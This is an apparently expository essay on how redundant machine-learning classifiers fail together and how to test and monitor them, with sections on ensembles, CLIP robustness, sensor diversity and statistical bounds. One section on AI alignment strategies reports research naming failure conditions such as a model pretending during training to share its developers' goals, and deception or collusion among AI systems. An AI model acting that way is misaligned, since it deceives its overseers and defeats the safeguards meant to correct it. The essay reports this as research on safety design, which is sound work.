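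An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks performed about as well on CIFAR-10 as one wider network, and their gains over a single ResNet-18 came mostly on the same images. Abe and colleagues measured both networks' gains image by image and found that they had a correlation of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the remade one.

Members of an ensemble disagree more on shifted data because each network is uncertain about more of the images, not because the networks start to behave differently from one another. Many researchers had taken the extra disagreement as a sign of useful diversity. But when Abe and colleagues compared original and shifted images on which the members were, on average, equally uncertain, the spread of the members' answers was nearly the same.

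These experiments average the members' probabilities, whereas in some systems any single detector can raise the alarm. An assessor cannot infer the joint miss rate of such a system from an ensemble's position on the accuracy line. Still, these results and the ImageNet overlap figures give little reason to expect much protection from a reseeded copy. A new architecture is somewhat better, but an assessor should still treat it as a modest change.

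### Different training methods and training data

The largest increases in error inconsistency in the ImageNet comparison came from models that differed in both training method and data, so it is hard to separate the two effects. SimCLR, trained on ImageNet with a different method, had an error inconsistency of 12.8% with ResNet-50. A small vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet reached 12.5%. Neither change alone raised error inconsistency more than a new architecture did. Models trained on independently collected images and text, and not on ImageNet's labels, reached over 21%.

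When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues used ImageNet's labels to train a final layer on top of ALIGN, its error inconsistency with ResNet-50 fell from 23.0% to 16.8%. The two models' errors had become more alike relative to chance. But ALIGN's accuracy also rose from 75.5% to 84.7%, so by the formula above, the pair's joint failures fell from 12.5% to 11.0%. The pair with the fewest joint failures is therefore the better choice, even if another pair has less similar errors.

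A small CLIP model did better on human-made objects, while ResNet-50 did better on animals and other natural subjects. Each tended to be more confident on the images that only it classified correctly, which helps a system that averages their answers. Two ResNet-50 networks trained with different random seeds showed almost no such specialisation.

For language models, *LLMs on the Line* also suggests that the choice of data matters more than the choice of architecture. The study compares over 6,000 saved copies of models, including Llama, which is a transformer, and Mamba, which processes text quite differently. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve that relates a model's losses on different datasets, while changing the architecture barely moved it. The table gives the average loss on several test tasks for models with about 420 million parameters.

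| Pretraining data | Llama | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| C4, general web text | 4.78 | 4.75 |
| The Pile, a mixed collection without copyrighted material | 4.68 | 4.70 |
| FineWeb-Edu, educational web pages | 4.04 | 3.88 |

For a given dataset, the two architectures' losses differ by at most 0.16, whereas replacing C4 with FineWeb-Edu lowers the loss by 0.74 for Llama and 0.87 for Mamba. This is good evidence that training data affect what a model does well, but only indirect evidence about redundancy, because two models with the same loss may get different questions wrong. The researchers leave open whether models trained on the same data behave alike.

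Models from two companies may have been trained on overlapping data. Developers of large language models, for example, probably use much of the same public web text. More accurate models also tend to share more wrong answers. An engineer should ask each supplier what data its model was trained on and, whatever the answer, measure how often the models fail on the same inputs.

### Pretraining and effective robustness

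Pretraining on other data is the best-documented way to get a model above the accuracy line. Researchers call the distance above it effective robustness:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − OOD accuracy that the line predicts from ID accuracy.

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, while the original CLIP models lose about 6. A conventional model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet would therefore score about 63% on ImageNet-V2, and a CLIP model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 69%. This 6-point difference is the CLIP model's effective robustness.

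Pretraining does not always have this effect. Fine-tuned ImageNet models stayed on the line for CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images but not for the wildlife photographs. Miller and colleagues found that the wildlife models' position also depended on weight decay, a setting that discourages large weights. Two CLIP models the team tested on CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning were only slightly above the line.

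Fang and colleagues tried to find out why CLIP is robust. They considered the number and source of the training images, learning from text, the wording of the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss, which rewards a model for matching each image with its own caption.

To test the role of text in CLIP's robustness, researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with ordinary labels. At a given ImageNet accuracy, the two networks had about the same accuracy under distribution shift, well below CLIP's.

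They then pretrained a network on about 15 million images from YFCC, a collection of captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP training produces effective robustness. They didn't use the captions in pretraining, but fine-tuned the network on the photographs whose captions named exactly one ImageNet category. It had 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on the same collection scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the simpler network was about as robust without a language model. Different prompts and contrastive losses did not explain CLIP's advantage either, and earlier experiments had shown that training on fewer images from the same source leaves a model on the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy under shift.

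The experiments are strong evidence that CLIP's robustness does not come from learning from text. The team attributes it mainly to the source and variety of the training images. They reached this explanation partly by ruling out alternatives, and their networks were far less accurate than the original CLIP models. It is still the best-supported explanation, and it agrees with the language-model results.

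### Problems with measuring effective robustness

A model can seem robust because of the test set used to measure its in-distribution (ID) accuracy. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compares models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC. When ID accuracy is measured on the ImageNet test set, the YFCC models generally have higher out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy than ImageNet models with the same ID accuracy. The ranking mostly reverses when ID accuracy is measured on a YFCC test set. This happens because a model tends to score lower on a test set that does not match its training data. A line fitted to predict OOD accuracy from ID accuracy then predicts a lower OOD accuracy for that model, so its actual OOD accuracy looks better by comparison.

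If the candidate classifiers were trained on different data, an assessor should compare their error rates at the new site directly, because their distances from a single trend line may mostly reflect the choice of test set.

The training data may also already contain the kinds of images that a test treats as unfamiliar. Researchers often test models on drawings, paintings and other renditions to see how well they cope with an unfamiliar style, but image collections from the web contain many renditions. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues selected about 57 million natural images from LAION, a huge web collection of images and text, leaving out renditions, and trained CLIP models on them. For comparison, they trained other CLIP models on equally large random samples of the unfiltered collection.

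*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* compares CLIP models trained only on natural images with models trained on a mix of natural images and renditions such as drawings. The models trained only on natural images did about as well or better on natural test images, but on most rendition test sets they reached only about 40% of the other models' accuracy. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle new styles therefore comes from having seen those styles in training.

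An engineer benefits when a model's training data already includes the new conditions. But a good score on drawings is weak evidence of how a model will perform under conditions that are rare on the web, such as images from a new medical scanner. Two large web-trained models may both lack such images in their training data.

Training on different web collections may give models different weaknesses. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) compares CLIP models trained on LAION with others trained on WIT, another collection of images and text. The two groups followed different trends for each visual factor, such as changes in an object's shape or pattern, and neither collection was better for every factor. These results are accuracies, so they don't measure how often two models fail on the same image.

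### A model above the line may still fail on the same inputs

Suppose a conventional classifier has 80% accuracy after a shift and a more robust one has 90%. They could fail together on anywhere from 0% to 10% of inputs. If the conventional classifier also makes every error the robust one makes, they fail together on 10% of inputs. Replacing the conventional classifier with the robust one would then halve the error rate, but keeping both would add no further protection.

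*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) provides some direct evidence that robust models make different errors from conventional ones. The effectively robust models in the study correctly classified 10% of the examples that every other model in the collection got wrong. This is encouraging for an engineer who wants to back up a conventional model with a robust one. It would also be useful to know how often conventional models are right when the robust one is wrong, because they could help it only on those inputs.

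Fine-tuning can remove the advantage of using different pretrained models. Andreassen and colleagues found that models pretrained on larger datasets showed effective robustness partway through fine-tuning but had lost it by the end. A team that fine-tunes two different pretrained models to completion on the same labelled data could therefore lose some of the protection it chose them for. It should measure joint failures on the finished models.

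Two models that rely on different spurious features can sometimes correct each other even when both are wrong. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a brown dog standing on grass. In the training data, cows stood on grass and camels had brown fur. Both models use the animal's shape, but one also uses the background and the other also uses the fur.

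| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the model that uses the background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Score from the model that uses the fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

When two models misclassify a photo of a dog in different ways, "dog" can still have the highest average score. Lin and colleagues found many such cases when they averaged the weights of a pretrained CLIP model with those of a version fine-tuned on ImageNet. The averaged model correctly classified a substantial share of the shifted images that both originals had got wrong.

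The example needs at least three classes. With only two, if both detectors give a real danger a probability below 50%, their average is also below 50%, so averaging cannot correct a joint miss at that threshold. The team would have to lower the alarm threshold and accept more false alarms, or find a detector that recognises the danger.

### Different sensors and checks without learning

Two classifiers that read the same camera image can both fail because the image lacks the necessary information. A second kind of sensor can supply the missing information. The US rule of dual phenomenology applies this principle to missile warning. The rule is useful because the sensors rely on different physics, whether or not learned classifiers read them.

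An infrared satellite detects the heat of a rocket's exhaust, while a radar sends out radio waves and detects their reflection from the missile. Sunlight reflected from a cloud might look like heat from a launch, but it would not create a matching radar track, and interference with the radar would not create a hot exhaust plume. Because both sources must confirm the missile, using two different signals mainly protects against joint false alarms. However, operators must wait for confirmation until the missile comes within the radar's view.

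If two detectors sense different kinds of physical signal, a problem that affects only one kind does not make both fail. They can still fail together for other reasons, especially if engineers add learned classifiers to both. This table gives invented examples for a car with one camera detector and one radar detector.

| Common cause | How both detectors could miss a pedestrian |
|---|---|
| Shared labels | People label pedestrians in camera images, and the team copies the labels to the radar data. Pedestrians hidden from the camera have no label, so the radar detector also learns to ignore them. |
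| Simulated training data | One simulator produces the training data for both sensors and never includes a person lying on the road. |
| Shared assumptions | Both detectors discard objects that seem to be outside the car's path, and both use the same wrong map to decide where that path is. |
| Upstream evidence | Both receive the car's speed from one faulty sensor and treat a stationary pedestrian as background. |

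In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) propose a way to count such common causes in groups of AI agents that vote on whether to approve a risky action, such as deleting a copy of a database. An engineer lists the possible root faults, such as an outdated data feed, and records which agents each fault could affect. Their measure, the structural epistemic cut, is the smallest number of root faults that can together affect enough agents to approve the action.

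Suppose an action needs three votes out of five, and three reviewers use the same outdated feed. One fault can then reach enough reviewers, so the cut is 1. Adding more reviewers while still requiring three votes cannot raise it. Requiring four votes would raise it to 2, because an unsafe approval would need another fault as well. In general, if approval requires m votes and no single fault reaches more than r reviewers, then

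m/r, rounded up ≤ cut ≤ m.

Three different models that all read one corrupted feed therefore have a cut of 1. When two votes are enough for approval, He and Yu give a cut of 2 to three copies of the same model that read separate evidence. That calculation leaves out faults in the model itself, which would affect all three copies. Copies of one model often make the same errors, so the omission could make a weak arrangement look safe.

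The method is a useful design check because it makes engineers trace where each reviewer's information comes from. It does not give a failure probability, so a system with a cut of 1 could be safer than one with a cut of 2 if its single fault is extremely rare. He and Yu support the method with proofs and simulations, but not with failure data from working systems.

A check without machine learning can remove the training data as a common cause. For example, a fixed rule could make a car brake whenever its radar reports an object in its path closer than the stopping distance,

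speed² / (2 × deceleration).

A radar-based rule can brake when an object is within the vehicle's braking distance, which is 40 metres at a speed of 20 metres per second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. The rule needs no labels and does not have to recognise the object, so an unusual pedestrian is no harder for it than an ordinary one. But it may brake for a harmless metal plate, and it still fails if the radar detects nothing or the speed reading is wrong.

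The failures of fixed rules can be correlated with each other and with those of learned classifiers. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programmers who worked separately still made some of the same mistakes. A different sensor or a fixed rule could fail on such different inputs that joint failures are rarer than they would be if failures were independent, but an assessor would have to measure this before claiming it.

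### When a less accurate backup is worth having

A backup that makes different errors may also make more errors overall. The formula for joint failure implies that replacing one backup with another helps only if error inconsistency rises by more than the backup's error rate does. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' figures include examples of both outcomes. Each model in this table is a possible backup for the same ResNet-50.

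| Backup | Accuracy | Exactly one right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another ResNet-50 with a new seed | 76.2% | 8.5% | 19.4% |
| A ResNet with 101 layers but half the width | 74.3% | 9.7% | 19.8% |
| A small CLIP model without ImageNet training | 63.3% | 26.8% | 16.8% |

Compared with the reseeded copy, the narrower ResNet has an error rate 1.9 points higher, but its error inconsistency with the original is only 1.2 points higher, so joint failures rise slightly. The CLIP model's error rate is 13 points higher, but its error inconsistency is 18 points higher, so joint failures fall by 2.7 points. An engineer who chose the backup by accuracy alone would reject the CLIP model first, although it has the fewest joint failures with the original.

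A backup model that fails on different images helps only if the system can use its correct answers. With the CLIP backup, a system that always chose the correct answer when either model gave it would be right on 83.2% of images. Averaging the two models' probabilities gave only about 78%, compared with 77.3% for two ResNet-50 networks trained from different random seeds. If the system instead sent every disagreement to a person, they would have to review at least 27% of images with the CLIP backup, compared with at least 8.5% with the ResNet-50 pair.

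When either of two detectors can raise the alarm, the system does not need a way to tell which one is right. The engineer can accept a weak backup if it catches dangers that the main detector misses, but has to count the extra false alarms. If both detectors must agree to raise the alarm, a backup that often misses real dangers could make the system worse.

### Shared failure modes in AI safety measures

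AI safety researchers face a similar problem when they combine several protective techniques. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2026), Dung and Mai ask whether such techniques would fail under the same conditions. For ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together.

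Dung and Mai compare seven techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them. Three of the techniques fit easily into current training. One trains a model on human ratings of its answers, one uses ratings from another AI model, and one lets a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge all three to be vulnerable to five of the same conditions:

- AI capabilities become extreme or increase in sudden jumps.
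- The model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Narrow training, for example on insecure computer code, causes harmful behaviour in many other areas.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- The model generalises from its safety training in a dangerous way.

Using these three together would therefore add less protection than you would expect from three techniques. A more promising pair is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which detects and changes patterns of activity inside a model. In Dung and Mai's summary table, only dangerous generalisation clearly defeats both. But they knew of no demonstration of debate in a highly capable general-purpose system, so the combination remains a research proposal.

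Dung and Mai also argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual failure modes to a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as existing techniques. The CLIP example suggests that this can work, but the narrower ResNet shows that it can also backfire. Choosing well requires estimates of how often each technique fails and how often techniques fail together, which Dung and Mai do not have.

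Their judgements are also uncertain, as they acknowledge by calling the analysis exploratory. One of the techniques, iterated amplification, has people break hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems. Their summary table rules out deception and collusion as failure modes for it, but they accept in the text that both may occur. Two techniques vulnerable to the same condition may also fail on different occasions, just as two classifiers that both lose accuracy in fog may miss different pedestrians.

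## Testing and monitoring redundant classifiers in service

An engineer who has chosen classifiers that seem likely to fail on different inputs still has to test whether they do. The tests should treat the classifiers and the rule that combines them as one system, because the classifiers' individual error rates do not determine how often the system fails.

### Running the whole set on the same cases

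The tester runs all the classifiers on the same labelled cases, using the exact versions that will go into service, and records each classifier's answer, the correct answer and the system's final action. The tester can then easily count joint failures. Dangerous cases are enough if either classifier can raise the alarm alone, but the tester also needs harmless cases if both must agree.

The National Academies recommend starting from a catalogue of scenarios that covers all conditions of use and checking performance in each scenario, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing. They also recommend a separate verification team that sets its own data requirements and collects its own data. This separation is especially valuable for redundant classifiers. If one team collects both the training and the test data and leaves out people in wheelchairs, every classifier may fail on them, and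 the test will contain no case that reveals the failure.

They also suggest altering image backgrounds, which can expose a classifier that relies on spurious correlations. A tester can give both classifiers in a redundant pair the same altered images and count how often both predictions change. If this happens often, the classifiers probably rely on the same pattern.

A random split of the data puts images from the same hospital and scanner into both the training and the test set, so it measures only ID performance. To estimate performance at a new site, the tester needs whole environments that nobody has used to train the classifiers, choose between them or set their alarm thresholds. A team with few environments can hold out each one in turn and retrain the classifiers every time. But each round tests different classifiers, so the finished set still has to be tested on environments that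 nobody used to develop it.

The tester should report results for the worst environment and subgroup as well as the average. Stanford HAI warns that averaging results across datasets can hide critical variation. Suppose two detectors fail together on 5% of cases at one hospital and never at nine others. If each hospital contributes the same number of cases, the average joint failure rate is only 0.5%.

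The worst result is partly due to chance, however. Suppose the true joint failure rate is 0.5% at each of 20 hospitals, and each supplies 300 cases. There is about a 75% chance that at least one hospital will have four or more joint failures, a rate of 1.3% or higher. The tester should therefore publish the counts and collect more cases from the worst environment before concluding that it differs from the others.

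### How many cases a claim needs

If n independent cases produce no joint failures, the 95% upper bound on the joint failure rate is about 3/n, which is the earlier rule N ≈ 3/p solved for p. Supporting a claim that the rate is at most one in a million therefore requires about three million cases without a joint failure. A few joint failures do not refute the claim, but they increase the number of cases required to support it.

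| Joint failures observed | 95% upper bound on the rate | Cases needed for one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 7.8 million |

The tester must set the number of cases in advance, because someone who keeps adding cases until the bound looks good enough will pass too many bad systems. Retraining a classifier after a failure restarts the count, since the new version may fail on different cases.

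Cases that resemble one another count for less. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, study panels of language models that judge which of two answers is better. They estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. A tester can apply the same formula to cases. Suppose three million video frames come from 10,000 drives of 300 frames each, and joint failures within a drive have a correlation of 0.1. Each drive is then worth 300 / 30.9, or about 10 independent frames, and the whole collection about 97,000. With no joint failures, it supports a claim of about one in 32,000. The formula works best for averages and is only a rough guide for rare events, but the loss is too large to ignore.

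Counting each classifier's answer as a separate observation is also a mistake. Hossain and colleagues compared good answers with bad ones on samples of 100 test cases, using ten judges. When they treated all 1,000 votes in a sample as independent, the difference was significant in 79% of the samples. When they counted each case once, it was significant in 52%.

### How many environments a claim needs

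Three million cases from one city are very weak evidence about any other city, however strong the evidence they provide about the first. To generalise, the assessor has to count environments rather than cases. Suppose a severe shift is one that raises the joint failure rate above 1%, and the assessor samples m environments independently from all those in which the system will operate. If none shows a severe shift, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of environments with severe shifts is about 3/m. This formula slightly overstates the bound for small m, so ten environments without a severe shift give 26%, not 30%.

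Even if a sample of 100 hospitals shows no severe shift, 3% of all hospitals could still have one. If the classifiers fail together on 10% of the cases at those hospitals, the overall joint failure rate could be 0.3%, which is 3,000 times one in a million. Reducing this upper limit to one in a million would take a sample of about 300,000 hospitals with no severe shift.

Each environment also needs enough dangerous cases to reveal a severe shift. About 300 without a joint miss would rule out a joint-miss rate of 1% with 95% confidence. Because such a test would still fail to detect a 1% rate one time in 20, the bound on severe shifts rises from 3/m to about 3.2/m.

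In practice, environments are rarely a random sample. Hospitals that volunteer for a trial may be better equipped than others, and nobody can sample next year's conditions. The National Academies raise the same problem for tests with unfamiliar objects. These tests are valid only if the objects are representative of the ones the system will encounter later, and no one can check that before deployment.

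The US Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) requires that, before a weapon receives its enabling signals, the probability of a nuclear detonation be at most one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions and one in a million per credible accident. Nobody could stage the three million accidents needed to confirm the second figure, so designers depend heavily on physical features. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes such features, including two different electrical locks and a part that fails early and leaves the weapon unable to detonate. Learned classifiers rarely have a comparable physical argument for their reliability, so a claim of one in a million would have to rest almost entirely on testing.

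### Disagreement as an alarm

Correct answers are usually unavailable while the system is running, but a computer can compare the classifiers' answers on every input and raise an alarm when they differ.

With two classes, this alarm misses every joint failure, because two classifiers that are both wrong always give the same answer. Rearranging the earlier formula for joint failure gives

average error rate = ½ × disagreement rate + joint failure rate.

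The operator can measure the disagreement rate without labels. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (Huang, Ma and Michailidis, 2026) uses a bound with the same two parts and notes that estimating the change in joint error requires labels from the new environment.

A rising disagreement rate can still reveal a shift. The new scanner raised the disagreement rate between two tumour detectors from 5% to 14.3%. An operator would notice this within days, even though the alarm did not flag any of the images that both detectors got wrong. But the rate can also stay flat, as it did when a scanner mark caused errors in all the detectors at once.

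### How well the alarm works in practice

The best direct evidence comes from a study of a commercial brain-bleed detector cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. For *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five other networks for the same task and compared their answers with the detector's on 2,919 scans.

| Answers of the five monitoring networks | Detector right | Detector wrong | Detector's error rate |
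|---|---|---|---|
| All agreed with the detector | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 34.9% |

The detector was wrong four times as often when at least one network disagreed with it, so disagreement is informative. However, all five networks agreed with 138 of its 592 errors, or 23%. Most of these were on scans with very faint bleeding or features that closely resembled bleeding, so the monitors failed on the same hard cases as the detector.

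An alarm on every disagreement would have flagged 45% of the scans, so Fang and colleagues set stricter thresholds. When the detector found no bleeding, for example, they flagged the scan only if all five networks disagreed. Even so, the alarm was not always worthwhile. For these negative results, if 5% of patients had bleeding, correcting the flagged errors improved accuracy by 0.41%, while 1.4% of cases were false alarms.

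A less similar monitor catches more errors but may flag far more inputs. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI judged 91% to 93% of cases correctly. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The average correlation was 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones, whose accuracy averaged 66%. These averages suggest that a second leading model would disagree with about 40% of the first one's errors and flag 6% or 7% of all cases, while a small model would disagree with about 55% of the errors but flag 35% of cases.

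Other monitors look for a change in a batch of inputs instead of judging each one. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, developed one called D3M. It works in three steps:

1. Train the classifier so that its last layer gives a range of plausible scores for each input instead of a single set.
2. Draw many alternative sets of answers from that range for batches of original data. For each batch, record the largest share of inputs on which any set disagrees with the classifier's normal answers.
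3. Repeat the calculation on new data, and raise the alarm if the result exceeds a high percentile of the recorded values.

The table gives the share of harmful shifts that D3M detected at a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. Detectron is an older disagreement method that retrains models during monitoring. The last column gives results for MMD-D, a statistical test for a change in the data that doesn't measure disagreement.

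| Shift | D3M, 10 inputs | D3M, 50 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs | MMD-D, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease data from other hospitals | 38% | 69% | 82% | 27% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 40% | 74% | 83% | 5% |
| Camelyon17 | 89% | 99% | 96% | 69% |

D3M detected a harmful shift from only 50 unlabelled inputs, and it raised few alarms on hospital records from later years, when the model's performance had hardly fallen. But its results varied widely between runs, especially on the heart disease data. With weekly checks, a 10% false-alarm rate would mean about five false alarms a year. Because all of D3M's alternative answers come from the same network, an error in the network's earlier layers could affect them all.

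ALine failed badly on Camelyon17, so the result on that dataset suggests that disagreement can help detect a problem even when it gives a poor estimate of how much accuracy has fallen.

### More than two answers

When there are more than two possible answers, classifiers that are all wrong may still disagree and set off the alarm. An alarm based on disagreement cannot catch an error when every model gives the same wrong answer, so Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, calls the share of questions where this happens the shared-error floor. For models from four developers, the floor was 0.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems; 3.0% on the science questions of GPQA; and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options.

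Liu also gives a formula for this floor. It assumes that the difficulty of questions follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and that a wrong model chooses the most tempting wrong answer with probability s. For M models, the floor is

sᴹ × probability that all M models are wrong.

Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of inputs and the models' errors have a correlation of 0.4. Three models are then all wrong on 2.8% of inputs, and five on 1.5%. If the errors were independent, these rates would be 0.1% and 0.001%. With two classes, s is 1 and the floor is 2.8% for three models and 1.5% for five. If s is 0.8, the floor falls to 1.4% for three models and 0.5% for five.

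The formula's predictions were off by an average of 0.9 percentage points on seven tests. That is good for a formula with so few inputs, but on one set of olympiad problems it predicted 2.2% when the true floor was 4.0%. I would use it to compare designs but not to support a safety claim.

### Checking cases on which the classifiers agree

Besides the flagged cases, the operator should label a random sample of the cases where the classifiers agree. Labeling ten of these a day for a month without finding an error is enough to show that fewer than 1% of the agreed answers are wrong. At the same pace, it would take about 820 years to show that fewer than one in a million are wrong.

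Random checks can catch a large deterioration but cannot confirm a very low joint failure rate. Tracking the average correlation between the classifiers cannot replace these checks. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors became concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation could fall while majority decisions became less reliable.

### What the fallback must do

After an alarm, the system needs a fallback that reaches a safe state in the time available, without relying on the disputed answers or on a faulty input that may have caused them. The National Academies give the example of a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down and move closer, which may give the camera a better view. If the object is unfamiliar and could move, the car should leave a wide margin. For a flagged brain scan, the radiologist can ignore the detector's answer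 and read the scan as usual.

The fallback must also handle the number of alarms after a shift. If the tumour detectors process 1,000 images a day, the new scanner raises daily disagreements from 50 to 143. A hospital with only enough pathologists to review 50 images a day would soon have a backlog.

A rise in the disagreement rate over many cases needs a different response, because the operator does not yet know what has changed. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that the same shift in the data can come from a change in the population or from a fault in the software that prepares the model's inputs. They reproduce both kinds of change in older data with known labels to estimate how well the model now performs and how much a repair would help. In their experiments with simulated faults, separating the two causes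 generally improved both estimates.

Until the cause is clear, the operator should label some new cases and stop relying on the joint failure rate from the original test. According to Nguyen and colleagues, possible next steps include retraining, a deeper audit and a shadow deployment, in which a replacement runs alongside the old model but its answers are not used. If the operator retrains any classifier, the whole set needs a new joint test.

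The National Academies also recommend that every learned component have its own novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is too unfamiliar to process reliably. But a network learns to represent only the features that its training required, so it may miss a new object that differs in other ways. Novelty detectors trained on the same data could miss the same objects, so the joint test should include them.

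### Standards and guidance

The National Academies cite several standards that apply here. IEC 61508 covers the functional safety of electronic and programmable systems, and the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers functional safety and AI. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires evidence and reasoning for every safety claim. A developer who claims that two classifiers fail independently therefore has to support that claim with evidence and reasoning.

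In 2025, the National Academies found little guidance in standards, engineering practice or academic research on how to evaluate learned components once they are part of a larger system or in operation. They also warned that additional safeguards may not fully compensate for a learned component whose performance degrades.

Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) report in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* that the FDA has proposed monitoring medical AI devices throughout their use as well as before approval. They urge policymakers to consider requiring healthcare AI vendors to provide such monitoring. They developed the method they recommend, but the case for monitoring does not depend on that method.

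Older nuclear rules are more specific about redundancy, though they were not written for learned classifiers. ONR's rough limits on common cause failures are a sensible check on any claim based on redundancy. For work on nuclear explosives, the Department of Energy requires a second independent safeguard that works when the first has failed, and the same requirement would suit a backup classifier.

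### Accepting or refusing a claim of independence

| What the developer offers | The assessor's response |
|---|---|
| Joint failures of the finished set, counted in held-out environments, with upper bounds | Accept a joint failure rate for those conditions |
| Different sensors, suppliers or training data, but no joint test | Ask for a joint test |
| A small joint test that is consistent with independence | Ask for more cases |
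| Accuracy estimated from agreement without labels | Ask for labelled cases from the new site |
| Separate error rates multiplied together, with no evidence of independence | Refuse |
| Rare disagreement as proof that joint failures are rare | Refuse |
| Many cases from one site as proof about all sites | Refuse |

A small joint test is weak evidence that two detectors fail independently. If each detector misses 1% of dangerous cases, independence predicts that both will miss one in 10,000. A test of 3,000 dangerous cases with no joint misses is consistent with that rate, but the 95% upper bound on the joint miss rate is one in 1,000, so the detectors might fail together ten times as often.

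Here is an invented example of a badly worded claim:

> The camera and radar detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians. Because they use different sensors, their failures are independent, and the car will miss only one pedestrian in 10,000 in all conditions.

A better claim for the same car might be:

> The car brakes if either detector signals. We tested the release versions of both detectors together on 30,000 pedestrian encounters, each from a separate drive, with 500 in each of 60 cities. We drew the cities at random from our planned service area and used none of them in development. Both detectors missed the pedestrian three times, always after dark. The 95% upper bound is one joint miss in 3,900 encounters for this mix, and one in 770 for the 6,000 encounters after dark. We do not claim that the detectors fail independently. The worst city had two joint misses in 500. No city had more than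 five, but up to 5% of the cities in our service area still could. We did not test in snow, and the car will not drive itself in it.

Three joint misses in 30,000 is exactly the rate in the first claim, but the test does not support a claim stronger than one in 3,900. After dark, the observed rate is five times the rate in the first claim. The second claim is less impressive but much more useful, because an assessor can check every number in it and decide whether one in 770 is acceptable at night.

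The assessor should accept the second claim only for the versions and conditions it names. A software update to either detector, a new type of camera, or a lasting rise in disagreement between them is a reason to test the pair again.
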